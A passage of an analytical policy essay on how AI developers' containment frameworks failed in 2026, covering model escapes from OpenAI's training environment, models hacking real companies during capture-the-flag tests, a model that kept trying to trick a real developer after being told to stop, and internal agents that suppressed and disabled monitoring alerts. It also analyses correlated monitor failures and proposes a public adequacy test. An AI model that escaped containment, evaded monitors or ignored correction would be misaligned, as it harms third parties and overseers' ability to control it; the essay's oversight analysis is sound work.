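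Most of the evidence that the rules were inadequate comes from OpenAI, which has some reason to prefer that conclusion. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law has no corresponding fine for having a weak framework. A developer is therefore better off saying that its rules were out of date than that its staff broke them. The payment-card council had the opposite incentive. Because it wrote the rules for other companies, it preferred to find that a breached company had not complied. Investigators should be most suspicious of a conclusion when it benefits the party announcing it.

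The state's lawsuit could avoid this problem. It reportedly relies on laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices, neither of which requires the state to prove that OpenAI broke its own framework. A court could find that OpenAI followed its framework fully and still endangered the public. That would be a public finding, by someone other than OpenAI, that the framework was inadequate.

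### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations. It found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs. All three occurred in "capture the flag" exercises, where a model must break into another machine on a network and retrieve hidden information. The models had received a fictional scenario, but the organisations they broke into were real (Associated Press).

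Anthropic's models were broadly trying to do what testers had asked, but the testers had not ensured that the models could reach only simulated targets. OpenAI's agents had broken out of an environment that was supposed to contain them. The Anthropic incidents therefore look more like poor execution, because a correctly configured network or a routine check for outside connections would apparently have prevented them.

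But the same fault affected more than one company. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked a company during cyber tests. A spokesperson for Irregular, the security start-up running the tests, said the episode involved the test-environment issue that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, again in tests run by Irregular. When several developers have the same kind of failure, the standard is inadequate in practice, even if each failure was somebody's mistake. A framework's rules should apply wherever the developer's models run, including on a contractor's computers.

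If one faulty environment from the shared contractor caused several of the disclosed incidents, they are closer to one failure than to several independent ones. A trigger based on the number of companies affected would then overstate the fault, while reviewers who considered each company alone might dismiss it as bad luck each time.

Anthropic's review is useful because it reports the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about 0.2 per 10,000. The invented containment standard would allow about 14 unauthorised external actions in that many runs, so Anthropic would seem to be well within the promised rate. This comparison is generous to Anthropic, because the standard counts every unapproved connection while the three incidents are all break-ins, and one incident may have involved several runs. Even at a low rate, the break-ins at three organisations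 would have refuted the standard's separate promise that no agent would gain access to another organisation's systems.

Another incident that summer was more worrying. The UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a simulated network when the model tried to trick a real software developer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic said in October that the model was very hard to divert from this attack, even when the company told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people (Associated Press). Better network settings would have kept the model away from the developer, but they would not have made it stop when told to. Companies whose frameworks rely on staff correcting a model during a test therefore need to reconsider whether staff can do so. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

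### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped all research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and decided case by case which could resume. In its August statement, OpenAI said it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. It said it was keeping its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence that the model behaved as intended, but did not say how much evidence would be enough.

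The new monitoring system has more definite rules. It checks the model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

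The rule about false alarms is the best of these changes. In July, runs continued unless someone had a reason to stop them. An unexplained alert is now enough reason to pause. But the rule applies to one run at a time, so staff could stop twenty runs in a month for breaches of the same boundary without anyone having to ask whether the boundary was badly designed.

A second containment failure came within weeks of the new arrangements. On 20 September a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. In August the company had said that it designed its new network controls so that a single compromised run or supporting service would not be enough to give unauthorised internet access. The September escape contradicts that claim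 if the controls were already protecting the run and only one of them failed. But OpenAI had described the controls as partly in place, so the escape may have happened where it had not finished installing them. If OpenAI had published in August which runs the controls covered, readers could tell these explanations apart.

On 28 September OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns and published guidelines for safety cases in training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases concentrate on deployment. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

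By November the documents had some practical effect. OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that gives each research job an identity number and checks it whenever the job requests output from a model. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every job involving agents must be linked to an approved safety case, and that staff or monitoring systems can cut a job off within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, no job can get output from a model. Linking permission to a safety case improves on the Preparedness Framework because if OpenAI withdraws a safety case, it can also stop the jobs that depend on it.

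The 35-second stopping time is the shortest part of the process. If the figures from August still hold, the alert may take 30 minutes and the staff's decision another 30, so an agent could have about an hour before anyone stops it. In the hospital example, the break-in took four minutes. Monitoring at this speed can limit the damage from an escape but will often come too late to prevent one, so OpenAI still depends on its sandboxes more than the stopping time suggests.

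### Layers that can fail together

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) combines these measures into one scheme with four layers of protection. OpenAI relies on each layer to a different degree as a model moves from research to use by employees and then by the public. During research it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, because it is not yet confident that the model is aligned. Alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important as the model gains access to more systems. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI now thinks that developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape.

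The scheme corrects the mistake of relying on a sandbox alone. Its own main assumption is that the layers do not fail together. Suppose a sandbox lets a model out in 1 of every 100 serious attempts and the monitors miss 1 escape in 100. If the two failures are independent, a model gets out unnoticed in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000 attempts. Now suppose that whatever defeats the sandbox also disables the monitoring half the time. The probability becomes

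0.01 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.005,

or about 1 in 200. The layers are as good as before when tested separately, but the combination is fifty times worse.

There is evidence that OpenAI's layers can fail in this way. In July, the company trusted the sandbox and left one model unmonitored because it thought the model had little ability. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, the layer meant to catch them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Control Room should help because it runs separately from the research jobs, but someone or something has to tell it to stop a job. OpenAI could test the assumption by giving its attacking models credit only when they escape without raising an alert, and could publish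 how often they succeed.

### Whether the rewritten framework has appeared

OpenAI said in August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together. It does not seem to have published a new version by the end of November. Its posts about safety cases and layers do not have the same standing as the framework. They describe current practice, which OpenAI can change by publishing another post.

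The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and referred readers to the existing framework. OpenAI had stated an expectation, not a promise, so it did not break a rule. But it had foreseen that the framework would not be good enough for a Critical model, and still applied it to Astra, with extra safeguards that it described elsewhere.

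The framework also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified what protection such a model needs. In August, after deciding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI continued some Astra training that met its new security requirements and paused the rest. OpenAI can reasonably say that these requirements were the specification. Nobody outside the company could show otherwise, because the framework never set out what the specification had to contain, and a single page could in principle satisfy the rule.

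### A condition OpenAI could adopt

OpenAI's new measures produce many results that could contradict a claim, such as escapes by its attacking models and alerts that staff confirm. OpenAI also tracks warning signs of misalignment during training and says it uses them in deciding whether to continue or modify a run. But it doesn't seem to state which results would show that the rules themselves are too weak. Under the November scheme, OpenAI judges at every stage whether the protections are "sufficient", and its determinations "may be reviewed" by the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 framework made that group responsible for assessing whether the safeguards for a deployment were sufficient, so the newer wording is, if anything, looser.

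The following condition uses systems that OpenAI already has.

> OpenAI's rules for containing models during research are inadequate if (a) a model in any research run reaches the live internet or another organisation's systems without permission, or (b) the monitors miss ten or more of the 100 violations that an outside assessor plants each quarter. If OpenAI failed to meet a requirement of the rules, the event still counts unless meeting that requirement would have prevented it. The assessor declares the result and publishes it within five days. If the rules are inadequate, OpenAI starts no new frontier training run until it has published revised rules and the assessor has tested them. Every safety case that relies on the failed safeguard also lapses.

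Part (a) can be absolute because OpenAI believes that frontier training should have no live internet access, so even one harmless visit to a website means that something has failed. Part (b) needs a number because no monitor catches everything. If the monitors catch 95 percent of violations on average, they will still miss ten or more in about 3 percent of quarters, which would be a false alarm. If they catch only 85 percent, they will miss ten or more in about 94 percent of quarters. Some of the planted violations should come from agents that do not write down what they intend, since OpenAI notes that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor. Others should begin with an attack on the monitoring.

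The assessor could be one of the outside organisations now working at the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give them access to monitoring systems where an evaluation requires it. OpenAI would have to widen its current agreements, because none of them seems to let an assessor declare that the company's rules have failed.

The escape of 20 September would have met part (a) unless it resulted from a missed requirement. So would the attack on Hugging Face, had the condition existed in July, and so would the Australian incident in June if it happened during a research run and anyone had noticed it. These matches don't show that the condition is well designed, because it was written with those events in mind. A fairer test would be whether it covers the next escape, which may look quite different. For example, the condition would not cover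 a model that stays inside its environment and leaves misleading instructions for its successors, unless the drafters add this to the list of violations that the assessor plants.

In September, without any such rule, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days because one model had gained limited access to the internet. That precedent weakens an objection OpenAI might raise, that a trivial connection could delay a very expensive training run. The condition is milder than the September pause in that runs already under way could continue if their safety cases did not depend on the failed safeguard, but it is stricter about new runs. OpenAI could not resume those just by repairing the flaw and would have to explain publicly why its rules had allowed it.
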